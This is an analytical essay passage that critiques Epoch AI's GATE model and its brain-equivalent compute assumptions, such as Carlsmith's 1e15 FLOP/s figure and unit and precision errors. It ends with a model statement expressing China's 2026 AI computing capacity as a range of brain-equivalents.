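Epoch AI's compute requirement rises from the easiest task to the hardest. The easiest is reading printed characters. A program that uses a million FLOP per character and reads 20 characters a second needs about 6e14 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI rounds up to 1e15. For the hardest task, Epoch AI starts from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, or 3e22 FLOP a year. It then adds "around 1-2" orders of magnitude because the brain "is known to be highly efficient", and arrives at 1e24 FLOP a year. This equals 3.2e16 FLOP/s, 32 times Carlsmith's figure.

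If "efficient" refers to energy, the argument is circular, because the brain's operations per joule are calculated from an estimate of its operations per second. That estimate is divided by the brain's power use, which is 20 watts whichever estimate is right.

Epoch AI may mean instead that the brain's methods get a lot done with each operation. But Carlsmith's 1e15 is already an estimate of how much compute a machine would probably need to match the brain's tasks, and a machine that copied the brain's methods would copy their efficiency too. If those methods are close to the best possible, the minimum required is closer to the amount that is enough, but neither amount rises.

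A better argument is that engineers may not find methods as good as the brain's. Carlsmith's estimate is conditional on having the right software, but an economic model has to deal with the software people will have. On this reading, Epoch AI has changed the meaning of "equivalent" from what is enough in principle to what the first capable systems will use. This is legitimate, but the extra 1.5 orders of magnitude are then a guess about AI software, and the brain's efficiency doesn't show how large the gap is.

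GATE also has a separate parameter for software. It measures computing in "effective" FLOPs, so each FLOP counts for more as algorithms improve, up to a default limit of 10,000 times its 2025 value (the accompanying text gives 100,000). If the requirement for the hardest tasks is in the same unit, AI starts 32 times less efficient than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and could end up 300 times more efficient. This is coherent, and Epoch AI could have presented it as an assumption about software in 2025.

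GATE starts with 1e28 effective FLOP a year for running AI systems, enough for 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks with the increase and about 300,000 without it. Making up the difference would take roughly four years at the model's initial rates of hardware and software progress, or less if spending on chips also grew.

Epoch AI calls the parameter highly uncertain and gives a range of 3e14 to 3e18 FLOP/s, two orders of magnitude either side of its estimate. The range includes Carlsmith's 1e15 but not the bottom of his range, 1e13. Users can change the value in an online version of the model, so anyone who rejects the efficiency argument can set the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks to 7.5 orders of magnitude instead of 9 and see how the results change. Neither of the other two papers makes its assumptions so easy to test.

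Users need to know which settings to consider together. The hardest task's compute requirement is the easiest task's requirement multiplied by the gap between them, and the easiest task's requirement can itself vary by two orders of magnitude in either direction. Moving both that requirement and the gap to their limits gives an overall range of 3e12 to 3e20 FLOP/s. The brain figure also affects GATE's estimate of the compute needed to train an AI system that can do every task, because that estimate comes from Cotra's biological anchors. Raising the running requirement doesn't raise the training requirement, though a higher brain figure would normally raise both.

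GATE also shows why the checklist covers rates and totals. It uses the number 1e24 both for the computing an AI system needs per year for the hardest tasks and for the total a human brain performs over its first 30 years. Epoch AI takes the second figure from Cotra and doesn't increase it. A reader who missed the units could conclude that an AI system needs only as much computing in total as a brain performs in those 30 years.

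Mixing number formats causes a larger error. To find the highest efficiency that chips could reach, Epoch AI starts from a limit of 5e15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit arithmetic and converts it to 3e14 for 16-bit, but then uses the 4-bit value in the calculation. The starting point for today's hardware is the NVIDIA H100's dense 16-bit peak of 1e15 FLOP/s. GATE's hardware can therefore improve about 17 times further than a 16-bit comparison would allow, although the two orders of magnitude that Epoch AI allows on this parameter cover the error. Shiller lists the same chip at 2e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic because he uses the sparse peak.

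### Is this too much for a rough unit?

A writer might reply that brain-equivalents are only meant to give a feel for a large number. Newspapers measure forests in football pitches, and readers don't expect a confidence interval. Sharma makes a similar case, comparing the paper to the Drake equation, which replaced vague ideas of vastness with numbers that other people could dispute and revise. The brain figure also doesn't affect comparisons between machines. China's total grew 19% whether we count in EFLOPS or brains, from 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 to the 2,592 that 周 and 赵 reported for the end of September.

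This is a fair defence of using a rough unit, but a football pitch is a much more precise one. The largest pitch the laws of the game allow has less than three times the area of the smallest, while Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000. Readers also know roughly how big a pitch is, but they can't be expected to have a similar sense of brain figures.

A range also takes up little space, since "between 60,000 and 13 million" is only five words. The rest of the checklist can go in a later paragraph or a note on methods, where the few readers who want to check the number will find what they need.

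Writers should print a range this wide even if they worry that it makes the headline look silly. Printing it doesn't weaken a conclusion that holds at both ends, and readers need to know if the conclusion holds at only one end.

### A model statement

For the June total of 2,185 EFLOPS, the statement below uses the estimated sustained rate of 874 EFLOPS, which brings the median down from 2.2 million brains to about 870,000. A headline could read:

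> In June 2026, China's AI chips, if fully used, had the raw computing power of about 900,000 human brains (probably between 60,000 and 13 million).

A report has room for the rest:

> China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, in 16-bit arithmetic. This is probably a sum of the chips' peak speeds. Assuming every chip runs at 40% of its peak, the sustained rate would be 874 EFLOPS, or 8.74e20 FLOP/s. "One brain" here means enough FLOP/s to do what a human brain can do, given suitable software, which may not exist yet. Carlsmith's 2020 review, chosen because it documents each input, gives ranges for synapses, firing rates and FLOPs per spike. Combining them gives a median of 1e15 FLOP/s per brain. The chips therefore equal about 870,000 brains, with a 90% interval of 60,000 to 13 million that reflects uncertainty in only those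 three inputs. If synapses need updating every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives, the median falls to about 280 brains. The count stays above 100,000 if a brain needs less than 8.7e15 FLOP/s, which has a probability of about 90% if counting spikes is the right method. By the end of September 2026 the national total had risen to 2,592 EFLOPS, which would raise these brain counts by 19%. None of these figures takes memory into account.
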